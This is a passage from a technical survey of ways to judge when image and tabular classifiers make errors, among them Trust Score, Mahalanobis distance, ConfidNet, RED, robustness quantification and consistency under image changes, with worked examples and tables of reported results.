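Jiang and colleagues also prove a theorem about their Trust Score, assuming that an input clearly closer to one class's dense region is more likely to belong to that class. With enough training data, a sufficiently high score then means that the classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class, and a sufficiently low score means that it disagrees. Agreement does not guarantee a correct prediction. If 60% of patients with certain symptoms have flu and 40% have a cold, the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts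 flu for all of them and is wrong about 40%. A network that also predicts flu may get a high Trust Score and be wrong just as often. Jiang and colleagues write that the score can predict when a classifier is making an unreasonable decision.

In their experiments, the Trust Score identified right and wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence on five small tabular datasets. It gave little or no improvement with image networks, and they call the result on CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". Corbière, Thome and colleagues found the same pattern in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). The Trust Score's AUROC was 0.975 against 0.971 for the MSP with a simple network on handwritten digits, but 0.885 against 0.915 on CIFAR-10.

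The usual explanation is that distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. If each input consists of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two inputs is √(2/D) times its average, where D is the number of dimensions. This is 100% of the average for two dimensions and 2.6% for 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR image. With 3,072 dimensions, nearly all inputs are therefore about equally far apart, and the ratio is close to 1. Real pixels are not independent, which weakens the effect. Jiang and colleagues also measured distances between logits, and between internal activations compressed to 20 numbers, and saw little difference, so dimension may not be the whole explanation.

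### Distances inside the network

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its activations, and later layers tend to place images of the same class close together. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes a method that stores the activations of all training examples before deployment. For a new input, it finds the 75 closest training examples in each layer and looks up their labels.

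For each candidate class, the method then counts the neighbours, across all layers, that belong to other classes. It compares this count with the counts for about 750 held-out examples, each computed for the example's true class. The p-value of the candidate class is the share of held-out examples with a count at least as high. The method predicts the class with the highest p-value. It reports that p-value as the credibility and 1 minus the second-highest p-value as the confidence.

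For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. For an ordinary cat photograph, 280 of them might be cats, 15 dogs and 5 foxes. Twenty neighbours then disagree with "cat", and if 600 of the 750 held-out examples had at least 20 disagreeing neighbours, the p-value for "cat" is 0.8. For "dog", 285 neighbours disagree, and if only 3 held-out examples had at least that many, the p-value is 0.004. The prediction therefore has a credibility of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.996.

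For a strange image, the neighbours might be 110 cats, 70 dogs, 60 foxes and 60 rabbits. If 30 held-out examples had at least 190 disagreeing neighbours and 15 had at least 230, the p-values for "cat" and "dog" are 0.04 and 0.02. The confidence is 0.98 because no other class fits well either, but the credibility is only 0.04. Credibility therefore detects the lack of support that the Trust Score misses. It ranks the image among held-out examples and does not give the probability that the prediction is right.

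Papernot and McDaniel gave images of letters to a network trained on handwritten digits. The average credibility was 6%, while the average MSP was 33%. For a network trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CIFAR-10 images had an average credibility of 15% and an average MSP of 52%. Credibility was also low for many ordinary house numbers, so these averages are not enough to tell which score better separates the two kinds of input. Comparing the scores' AUROCs would show this.

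The method has to store the whole training set's activations and search them for every prediction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarize each class by the mean of its activations, and describe the spread around those means with one covariance matrix that all classes share. Their score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from a mean relative to the usual spread in that direction:

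score = −(smallest value over classes of (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the new input's activations, μ is a class mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose a layer has two activations, the cat mean is (0, 0), and the activations vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both 10 units from the mean, but (10, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 10²/1² = 100 and (0, 10) has one of 10²/10² = 1, because a value of 10 is extremely rare for the first activation and common for the second.

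This score measures density, and its weakness is the reverse of the Trust Score's. It would show that the photograph 100 units from the cats and 300 from the dogs is far from the training data. But a photograph 2 units from both the cats and the dogs gets the same score as one 2 units from the cats and 20 from the dogs, even though the network is much more likely to confuse the classes in the first case.

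The Mahalanobis score works well on inputs from another source, although the results depend on how developers tune it. Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 and used the house numbers in SVHN as OOD data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the MSP detected 32% of the house numbers and the Mahalanobis score from the final layer detected 55%. Detection rose to 96% when they changed each input slightly to raise its score and then took a weighted sum of the scores from several layers.

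Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights using 1,000 images from each of the two datasets, so they had already tuned the detector on house numbers before the test. When they tuned it on adversarial images instead, the share it caught fell from 96% to 76%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the share fell from 92% to 42%, still above the MSP's 20%. The lower figures are the better guide for developers who do not know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

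Lee and colleagues also used the score to detect adversarial images. Against one strong attack on the CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC was 0.958 after tuning on images from the same attack and 0.939 after tuning on images from a simpler attack. A later section covers these attacks and MACS, another score that uses several layers.

### ConfidNet

Distances show where an input lies relative to the training data, but they do not reflect the network's mistakes. A more direct approach is to train a second model to recognize the inputs on which the first fails.

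Corbière and colleagues introduced ConfidNet, which predicts the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. For the photograph in the first section, the classifier gave probabilities of 0.774 for cat and 0.173 for dog. The MSP is 0.774 whatever the photograph shows, but the true-class probability is 0.774 if it shows a cat and 0.173 if it shows a dog.

A true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees a correct prediction, because no other class can have a higher probability. With K classes, a true-class probability below 1/K guarantees an error, because the probabilities average 1/K, so some other class must be higher. Between these limits, a wrong prediction can have a higher true-class probability than a right one. With four classes, for example, a prediction is wrong at 0.40 if another class has 0.45, but right at 0.35 if no other class exceeds 0.30.

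The true class of a new input is unknown, so ConfidNet estimates the probability that the classifier assigns to that class. It consists of a few layers that read the classifier's internal activations and output a number between 0 and 1. Its developers first keep the classifier fixed and train ConfidNet on labelled examples to minimize the squared difference between its output and the actual true-class probability. They then adjust a separate copy of the classifier's earlier layers for ConfidNet's use, which leaves the classifier's own predictions unchanged. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) reports that making ConfidNet deeper did not improve its estimates. A later section covers probes, which are similar detectors that read the activations of language models.

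The training set contains few errors to learn from, since the CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of new ones. True-class probabilities help because they differ even among correct predictions. A correct prediction at 0.55 was closer to being wrong than one at 0.99. Labels of "right" and "wrong" leave out this difference, and Corbière and colleagues got worse results when they trained on such labels.

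The classifier errs more often on held-out images than on training images, but there are fewer held-out images. Training ConfidNet on held-out images instead of training images made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, but it made the results much worse on handwritten digits, where the classifier rarely errs on either set.

Comparisons of error detectors often use average precision, which focuses on finding the errors. A user goes through the predictions from the lowest score upwards and, at each error, notes the share of predictions so far that were wrong. Average precision is the mean of these shares. For the ten invented predictions in the first section, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/8, so the average precision is 0.68. A random ranking would score roughly the error rate, here 0.30. Corbière and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures essentially the same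 thing.

| Dataset | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet | Precision for errors, MSP | Precision for errors, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.351 | 0.459 |
| SVHN | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.454 | 0.499 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.720 | 0.737 |

ConfidNet was better than the MSP on every dataset, but its AUROC was only slightly higher. Precision improved more, especially for handwritten digits, where errors are rarest.

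### RED

ConfidNet is itself a neural network, so its output for an unfamiliar input may be arbitrary, and nothing in the output shows this. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) proposes RED (residual-based error detection), a detector that also estimates the uncertainty of its own score.

RED keeps the MSP and learns a correction to it. Each labelled example in the classifier's training and held-out validation data gets a target of 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong. The residual is the target minus the MSP, so a correct prediction with an MSP of 0.8 has a residual of +0.2, and an incorrect prediction with an MSP of 0.9 has a residual of −0.9. RED then fits a Gaussian process to these residuals. This statistical model predicts a value for a new input from known values at similar inputs, and the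 variance of its prediction grows as the similarity falls. The new score is the MSP plus the predicted residual.

Suppose RED has learned from one example, the error at 0.9, and a new input also has an MSP of 0.9. Let the variance be 0.2 where there are no data, and let the residuals have a noise variance of 0.05. If the covariance between the two inputs is k, the predicted residual is k/0.25 × (−0.9), with variance 0.2 − k²/0.25.

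| New input | k | Predicted residual | RED score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the known error | 0.2 | −0.72 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Half as similar | 0.1 | −0.36 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The score is lower for inputs near a known error, which satisfies the local fit criterion. For an input unrelated to the known examples, RED leaves the MSP at 0.90, which would be misleading without the variance. The variance satisfies the density criterion. RED computes similarity from both the input's features and the classifier's probabilities, so the variance is lowest for inputs that resemble the known examples in both.

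Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 datasets from the University of California, Irvine's public collection, most of them small tables of measurements. They trained a small classifier ten times on each dataset, with a new random split of the data each time, and ranked eight detection scores by average precision for errors. They also tested larger image networks. The table's third column counts the datasets on which RED was significantly better, not significantly different, or significantly worse.

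| Score | Mean rank, 125 datasets | RED better / no clear difference / worse | Average precision, CIFAR-10 (VGG16) | Average precision, CIFAR-100 (VGG19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 1.39 | – | 0.499 | 0.734 |
| MSP | 2.93 | 87 / 35 / 0 | 0.471 | 0.718 |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 3.47 | 74 / 47 / 1 | 0.479 | 0.730 |
| Trust Score | 3.92 | 53 / 44 / 16 | 0.488 | 0.726 |
| Introspection-Net | 5.34 | 93 / 29 / 0 | 0.421 | 0.697 |
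| ConfidNet | 6.13 | 100 / 22 / 0 | 0.458 | 0.721 |

Introspection-Net is a small network that predicts from the logits whether the classifier is right. Two older methods, which the table leaves out, had mean ranks of 6.19 and 6.59. The worse of the two was a Gaussian process that predicts correctness directly from the input, which suggests that much of RED's performance comes from starting with the MSP. The comparison with the MSP covers 122 datasets because the classifier made no errors on the other three. RED has no errors to learn from when a classifier is right on every example in its training and validation data.

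RED's advantage was smaller on AUROC, where it was significantly better than the MSP on 61 datasets, worse on one and not significantly different on 60. Its gains in average precision were often small too. On a census dataset with 48,842 records, average precision was 0.419 for RED and 0.411 for the MSP. RED gained most where the classifier made few errors.

The Trust Score was the least predictable method. Its average precision was 0.785 on recognizing letters from 16 measurements, compared with 0.495 for RED and 0.461 for the MSP, but only 0.083 on a chemical dataset with 166 features, compared with 0.409 for RED and 0.372 for the MSP. It did better on CIFAR than in earlier studies. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest this is because they measured distances between logits, whereas Corbière and colleagues had used more dimensions.

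Two features of the tests favour RED. First, according to the appendix to the paper's 2020 version, RED was fitted from 20 random starting points in each run, and the reported result was the average of the three fits that did best on the measure in question. A user could not choose fits this way without knowing the test results, although in preliminary work statistics from the training data helped to identify good ones. Second, ConfidNet was given the raw features, or the logits in the image tests, instead of the classifier's internal activations that it was designed to use, so its low rank is weak evidence of how the original version would perform.

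Qiu and Miikkulainen also tested whether RED's variance could detect unfamiliar and manipulated inputs. For the OOD test, they scaled every feature of the real data to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then added separate samples made of Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. RED's variance detected the noise samples significantly better than the MSP on 101 of the 125 datasets and significantly worse on 9. It also beat RED's corrected score on 100 datasets. But independent noise has none of the relationships between features found in real data. Unfamiliar inputs in practice, such as patient records from a new hospital, would keep many of these relationships and might be harder to detect.

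For adversarial samples, the variance beat the MSP on 122 datasets and was never significantly worse, but much of this result was due to the design of the test. Qiu and Miikkulainen copied training inputs that the classifier had classified correctly and paired each copy with an invented output that gave probability 1.0 to a wrong class. Every such sample had the highest possible MSP, so the MSP could not flag them, and the paper describes the MSP's results as a purely random guess. The 122 wins show that RED can detect an output that does not fit its input. They do not show how well RED would detect a real attack, which changes the input and may leave the classifier less than certain.

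A more realistic test used the CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 SVHN images as OOD inputs. The variance detected them with an average precision of 0.863, compared with 0.830 for the MSP.

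## Indicators that test whether a prediction would survive a change

Some indicators measure how stable a prediction is when developers change the model or the input, on the assumption that unstable predictions are more often wrong. Unlike ConfidNet and RED, these indicators need no record of the classifier's errors. Changing the model tests whether the prediction depends on details that training may have got wrong, while changing the input tests whether it depends on image details that should not matter.

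### Changing the model

In *Robustness quantification* (2025), Detavernier and De Bock propose measuring how much epistemic uncertainty a prediction could tolerate, regardless of how much there is. Developers can calculate from the model alone how far the learned distribution would have to move before the prediction changed. Measuring the actual uncertainty would require knowing how far the learned distribution is from the one that produces new cases. If the data have changed since training, developers cannot find this out without labelled examples from the new data.

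The method applies to generative classifiers, which learn a joint probability for every combination of class and features, such as "flu, with fever and a cough". For a patient with fever and a cough, the classifier predicts the illness with the highest joint probability. Detavernier and De Bock surround the learned distribution p with a neighbourhood of size ε:

neighbourhood = all distributions (1 − ε) × p + ε × q, where q can be any distribution

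A prediction is robust at size ε if every distribution in the neighbourhood of that size gives the same predicted class. Its robustness is the smallest ε at which this fails.

Checking every distribution is unnecessary, because the worst one is easy to find. Suppose 8% of all patients have flu with a certain set of symptoms and 2% have a cold with the same symptoms, so the classifier predicts flu. The most damaging q puts all its probability on "cold with these symptoms". The joint probability of flu then falls to (1 − ε) × 0.08, and that of a cold rises to (1 − ε) × 0.02 + ε. They are equal when ε/(1 − ε) = 0.06, which gives ε = 0.06/1.06 = 0.057. In general:

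global robustness = Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ = joint probability of the top class − joint probability of the runner-up

Suppose another set of symptoms is a hundred times rarer, with joint probabilities of 0.0008 for flu and 0.0002 for a cold. The classifier gives flu a probability of 0.8 in both cases, so the MSP is the same, but the robustness falls from 0.057 to 0.0006 because Δ is the gap between the two class probabilities multiplied by the probability of the features. Global robustness therefore reflects the density criterion from the previous section, but it can give density too much weight. A 55% to 45% prediction for symptoms that 10% of patients share has a Δ of 0.01, while a 99% to 1% prediction for symptoms that 0.1% share has a Δ of 0.00098.

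The local measure changes the model's components instead of the joint distribution as a whole. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, multiplies the overall probability of a class by the probability of each feature given that class. Suppose flu and colds are equally common, fever has a probability of 0.8 with flu and 0.2 with a cold, and a cough has a probability of 0.5 with either. For a patient with both symptoms, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 for flu and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 for a cold. The local measure contaminates all of these probabilities by the same ε, in the direction that favours a cold. The two products become equal, at about 0.115, when ε = 0.169, so the local robustness is 0.169. This value has no closed formula, but a computer can find it quickly by trying larger and smaller ε.

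Detavernier and De Bock first tested both measures on artificial data, so they could control the size of the training set and how much it differed from the test data. As the training sets shrank and the difference grew, the robustness measures lost less of their ability to pick out correct predictions than five uncertainty scores did.

### Robustness against uncertainty scores

Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compare the two robustness measures with six uncertainty scores, including the MSP and the entropies of ten retrained models. They use 14 public datasets and two kinds of generative classifier: naive Bayes and generative forests, which combine many decision trees into one joint distribution. They evaluate each score by the area under its accuracy-rejection curve, where a larger area is better.

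In the standard setting, the local measure had the largest area on 6 of the 14 datasets with naive Bayes and on 7 with generative forests. No uncertainty score had the largest area on more than 3 datasets with naive Bayes. Detavernier and De Bock then made the task harder for naive Bayes by training it on only 50 examples and replacing each feature value in them with a wrong one 20% of the time. In this harder setting, the local measure had the largest area on 9 datasets and the global measure on one, up from none in the standard setting.

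Counting wins ignores their size. With naive Bayes in the standard setting, the local measure never beat the best uncertainty score by more than 0.007, but it lost by more than 0.03 on four datasets. Its worst loss was on SPECT Heart, a set of 428 heart-scan records, where its area was 0.892 and the best uncertainty score's was 0.951. The global measure reached only 0.574 there. Averaging the published areas over all 14 datasets gives a different picture from the win counts:

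| Classifier and setting | Wins for local robustness | Mean area, local robustness | Mean area, MSP | Mean area, total entropy of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, standard | 6 of 14 | 0.887 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| Generative forests, standard | 7 of 14 | 0.896 | 0.847 | 0.879 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 noisy examples | 9 of 14 | 0.842 | 0.829 | 0.834 |

For naive Bayes, the local measure was slightly worse than the MSP on average in the standard setting and better in the other two settings. It improved with little and noisy data, as the theory predicts. Its large advantage with forests may be due more to a weakness of the MSP than to the value of measuring robustness. In a later comparison of the same two kinds of classifier, *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026), rejecting the quarter of the forests' predictions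 with the lowest MSP left an accuracy of 85.3%, but rejecting nine tenths left only 81.4%. The forests' most confident predictions were therefore wrong unusually often, which makes the MSP easy to outperform.

The same paper tests whether the shape of the neighbourhood matters. Besides contamination, it limits how far the probabilities can move in two other ways: total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes, and chi-squared divergence, which divides each squared change by the original probability. With naive Bayes, the three robustness measures had mean areas of 0.877 to 0.884 over 11 of the 14 earlier datasets, and the uncertainty scores had mean areas of 0.877 to 0.882. Detavernier and De Bock do not name a best score because the differences are small and depend on the classifier and the rejection rate. Robustness has the practical advantage of needing only the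 trained model, whereas the ensemble entropies require training ten more.

All of these tests have limited relevance to neural networks. The classifiers are much simpler, none of the datasets has more than 3,000 examples, and the researchers removed every feature with continuous values, such as a measured length. Images consist of thousands of nearly continuous values, and most image classifiers do not learn a joint distribution.

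### Combining the two rankings

Robustness and uncertainty can disagree about a prediction, so a combination might do better than either. Their values are on different scales, so Detavernier and De Bock combine positions in the rankings instead. They sort the predictions from least to most reliable by each score and compute

hybrid position = γ × position by uncertainty + (1 − γ) × position by robustness

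With γ = 0.75, a prediction that ranks 2nd by uncertainty and 8th by robustness has a weighted average rank of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5, so it is rejected before one that ranks 5th in both, whose average is 5. The researchers choose γ for each dataset using its training examples, with an adjustment that limits overfitting.

Detavernier and De Bock first tried the hybrid with naive Bayes in *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025). On breast cancer records, the entropy of the predicted probabilities had an area of 0.9968, global robustness had 0.9961, and a nearly equal mixture of the two had 0.9978. The 2026 study reports that the hybrid was best in most cases, but many of these results were ties, because the hybrid copies one of the two rankings when γ is 0 or 1. For forests and the local measure, this happened on 12 of the 14 datasets, and the hybrid was strictly better than both of its components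 on the other two. For naive Bayes, it was strictly better on four datasets with the local measure and on eight with the global one.

Choosing the better ranking for each dataset still helps. On SPECT Heart, γ was 1, so the hybrid avoided the local measure's large loss. With naive Bayes, the mean area over the 14 datasets was 0.887 for local robustness, 0.894 for aleatoric entropy, and 0.898 for the hybrid of the two. A later section covers other ways to merge scores.

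### Applying the idea to neural networks

A typical neural network classifier is discriminative, meaning it gives the probability of each class for an input but not the probability of the input itself. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026) extends robustness to such models by using odds to measure the distance between distributions. Two distributions are close if the odds between any two events are similar in both.

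For the cat photograph from the first section, the network gives cat 0.774 and dog 0.173, so the odds are about 4.48 to 1. A different distribution can make dog the more probable class only if some of its odds differ by more than this factor. The robustness is 1 − 1/4.48 = 0.777, or in general:

robustness = (top probability − second probability) / top probability

In a softmax output, the ratio of the top two probabilities is exp(logit margin). The robustness is therefore 1 − exp(−margin), which for a margin of 1.5 is again 0.777. This increases with the margin, so it ranks a network's predictions exactly as the logit margin does. For neural networks, the result gives another reason to use the logit margin but cannot improve on it.

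Lassance and De Bock tested the measure on forests and other combinations of decision trees, not on neural networks. Accuracy on the remaining predictions rose as they rejected the least robust ones. They also used the measure to choose between two models for each input. On 11 of 15 datasets, one version of this method was more accurate than always using the single best model, but never by more than 0.2 percentage points. They warn that the measure may favour overconfident predictions and recommend calibrating the model first. However, temperature scaling would not change the ranking of predictions, because it divides every margin by the same number.

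*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes another option for neural networks, which uses checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save during training. For each input, the method counts the checkpoints whose predicted class differs from the final network's, and it can weight some disagreements more than others. A high score marks the prediction as unstable. If the first six of ten checkpoints predict "dog" and the last four predict "cat", as the final network does, the unweighted score is 6. If all ten predict "cat", the score is 0. The method requires no retraining, but developers must have kept the checkpoints and must run each input through all of them.

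### Changing the input

For image classifiers, it is easier to change the picture than the model. Kalita and Singh apply six mild changes to each image: a rotation by 2 degrees, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. They record two quantities. Label stability is the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same, and confidence deviation is the average absolute change in the MSP. The consistency score combines them:

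consistency score = 0.5 × label stability + 0.5 × (1 − confidence deviation)

Suppose the model labels the cat photograph "cat" with an MSP of 0.774, and keeps that label after five of the six changes but switches to "dog" after JPEG compression. The label stability is 5/6, or 0.833. If the MSP moves by 0.07 on average, the consistency score is 0.5 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 0.93 = 0.88.

The visible size of a change does not reliably predict its effect on a network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression altered the pixels less than the brightness change but flipped 21.7% of the frozen convolutional networks' predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightness. A frozen network keeps the internal layers it learned on ImageNet, and developers train only a new final layer for the task.

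### Why a flip depends on the margin

Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that connects these flips to the logit margin. Let the displacement be the list of changes in the logits when the image changes, and let its length be the square root of the sum of their squares. Then a flip requires

logit margin ≤ √2 × length of the displacement

To prove the inequality, suppose the prediction flips from cat to dog. Dog's logit has caught up with cat's, so the rise in dog's logit plus the fall in cat's is at least the original gap between them. That gap is at least the margin, which is the gap between cat and its closest competitor. Call the sizes of the two changes a and b, so that the margin is at most a + b. Since (a − b)² cannot be negative, (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), and a + b is at most √2 × √(a² + b²). The displacement includes both changes, so its length is at least √(a² + b²), and the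 margin is therefore at most √2 times that length.

The cat photograph has logits of 4.0 for cat and 2.5 for dog, a margin of 1.5. No displacement of the logits shorter than 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06 can flip the prediction. Lowering cat's logit by 0.75 and raising dog's by 0.75 is a displacement of exactly that length, and it ties them at 3.25, so the bound cannot be tighter.

The inequality suggests why consistency may add little. Whether a prediction flips depends on its margin and on how its logits move. The network's ordinary output already contains the margin, so consistency can add information only through the movement. Suppose two photographs have the same logits, but the network classifies one correctly and the other incorrectly. If the six changes tend to move both photographs' logits in the same way, no score computed from the changes can help distinguish the correct prediction from the incorrect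 one. Kalita and Singh prove that in this case the best possible combination of consistency and logits has the same AUROC as the best score computed from the logits alone.

They checked this condition by sorting predictions into ten groups by margin and comparing correct and incorrect predictions within each group. The average displacement separated them with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance, and label stability with 0.535. On ordinary images, then, the changes move the logits of correct and incorrect predictions by similar amounts, and the predictions that flip are mostly those with small margins.

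### Results on ordinary images

Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations on everyday photographs and retinal scans. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting misclassifications.

| Networks | Evaluations | MSP | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
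| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| 13 frozen networks of varied design | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles that share all but the last layer | 36 | 0.851 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score was worse than the MSP in every family, by 0.057 for the frozen convolutional networks (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). The score requires seven runs of the network per image instead of one, and in practice it took 8 to 15 times as long. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, where a second indicator would be most useful, label stability was no better than chance (0.508), while the margin reached 0.773.

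Neither adjusting the score nor strengthening the changes solved the problem. For the frozen convolutional networks, the score stayed at least 0.04 below the MSP under all four definitions of confidence deviation and with different weights for the two parts. For the fully trained networks, raising all six changes to the highest of five strength levels lowered the AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755.

Test-time augmentation, which also uses altered images, did beat the MSP on the fully trained networks. It averages the network's probabilities over several versions of an image, here made by mirroring it and shifting it by two pixels. The confidence of the averaged prediction had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the MSP. On the 13 varied networks, it only matched the MSP. Unlike the consistency score, which measures how much the versions disagree, averaging can improve the probability estimate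 itself.

### Noisy images

The theory also indicates that consistency should help on inputs whose logits are misleading, where right and wrong predictions with the same logits respond differently to a change. Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a public set of CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog.

Over all 19, the consistency score was slightly worse than the MSP (0.828 against 0.835), but on the four kinds of noise it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. The networks were overconfident on these noisy images, with an average confidence 0.38 above their accuracy. Blurring was the most useful change. A score that used only blur reached an AUROC of 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blur removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. On images that were already blurred,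 the full consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin.

A developer might hope to combine confidence and consistency and let a trained model decide how much weight to give each. For noisy images, the gain from adding consistency depended on what this model had learned from:

| Labelled examples used to fit the combination | Change in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
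| Corruptions that include other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |
| Corruptions other than noise | +0.002 |

When Kalita and Singh fitted the combination without any blurred images and then tested it on blurred images, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046. They conclude that these features help only under a shift that developers have already observed and labelled. The consistency score alone needs no labels and beat the margin on noisy images, so it could still be useful to someone who knows that a camera produces noise. But a user who does not know what is wrong with the images cannot know which score to prefer.

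### Attacked images

An attacker can manipulate the logits. Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would detect attacked images better than the MSP. They attacked the images with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error while keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

| Score | AUROC, pixels changed by up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
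|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of internal activations | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The MSP was worse than chance because the attack makes the network very confident in the wrong class. The consistency score beat it in all 42 runs at every strength. The best detector in the table applies the same six changes but measures how far the activations just before the final layer move, instead of using labels and confidence. The consistency score had no such advantage on images from other sources. On SVHN house numbers, its AUROC was 0.841, compared with 0.890 for the MSP.

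These attacks were not designed to evade the detector, so Kalita and Singh also tested an adaptive attack designed both to fool the network and to keep the wrong prediction stable under the six changes. A weight λ sets the importance of stability. At λ = 0, the only goal is to fool the network.

| Largest pixel change | λ | Attacks that succeeded | AUROC for detecting attacked images | AUROC for detecting errors on attacked images |
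|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 |

At λ = 5, attacked images are more stable than clean ones, so the detector fails completely, but fewer than one attack in ten still changes the prediction. Kalita and Singh take this to mean that an attack can rarely be both successful and stable. But at the middle setting, λ = 1, with the larger pixel changes, 86% of attacks succeed and the AUROC for detecting them is only 0.67. The test covered four networks and one form of adaptive attack, and stronger attacks might do better. A later section compares this approach with other detectors, including feature squeezing, which also checks whether simplifying an image changes the output.

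### A certificate against flips

Developers can use the flip inequality without altering each new image. If they know how far the six changes usually move the logits, they can identify predictions whose margins are too large for such shifts to flip them. Kalita and Singh use conformal prediction to turn this into a guarantee.

Developers first apply the six changes to each image in a calibration set, which needs no labels. They multiply the length of each image's largest displacement by √2, sort the resulting values, and choose a threshold that a new image's value will exceed with probability at most β. With 1,000 images and β = 0.05, the threshold is the 951st smallest value. A new image receives a certificate if its ordinary logit margin is above the threshold. If the threshold is 6, for example, an image with a margin of 7 receives a certificate, and the cat photograph, with its margin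 of 1.5, does not.

A certified image can flip only if its own value exceeds the threshold, so the probability that an image is certified and also flips is at most β. This bound holds only if the new images come from the same source as the calibration images, as with other conformal methods.

Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in 84 runs with frozen networks, and the guarantee held in every one. At β = 0.05, the share of images that were certified and flipped never exceeded 0.3%. Because the certificate is so conservative, it covered only 23% of images on average. Coverage ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another set of everyday photographs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it was below 1%.

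The network was right on 98.9% of the certified images and 82.6% of the rest. The certificate guarantees only that a prediction would not change, not that it is right. It works as a filter because it accepts predictions with large margins, which are usually right. Any other threshold on the margin would accept predictions in the same order, but developers can set the certificate's threshold without labels and know what it guarantees.

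### Stable but wrong predictions

A network can also give the same wrong answer under every change. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, this was most common on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans in four classes. One frozen network classified only 62.9% of the test scans correctly but had an average consistency score of 0.930.

Part of the cause was a difference in class frequencies. In the training data, 47% of the scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina. In the test data, each class made up 25%. Training had biased the network toward common classes. It recognized only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions for the rest were as stable as its other predictions.

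If developers know the new class frequencies, they can correct for the difference by adding log(new frequency / training frequency) to each class's logit. This adds 1.14 for drusen and subtracts 0.64 for normal scans, so drusen gains 1.78 relative to normal. Averaged over all the networks tested on these scans, the correction raised the share of drusen scans recognized from 14% to 53% and reduced the gap between average consistency and accuracy from 0.264 to 0.162. When an algorithm instead estimated the new frequencies from unlabelled scans, the gap fell only to 0.224.

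Unsuitable features from ImageNet do not appear to explain the rest of the gap. A network trained from scratch on retinal scans still had a gap of 0.206, and its gap was slightly larger than that of a frozen ImageNet network when Kalita and Singh compared the two at the same accuracy.

They also reproduced the effect of class frequencies on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the training data. The network then recognized only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, yet the average label stability for these images was 0.82. The gap between consistency and accuracy grew from 0.060 to 0.175, and correcting the class frequencies reduced it to 0.083.

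## Why good calibration and good error detection can come apart

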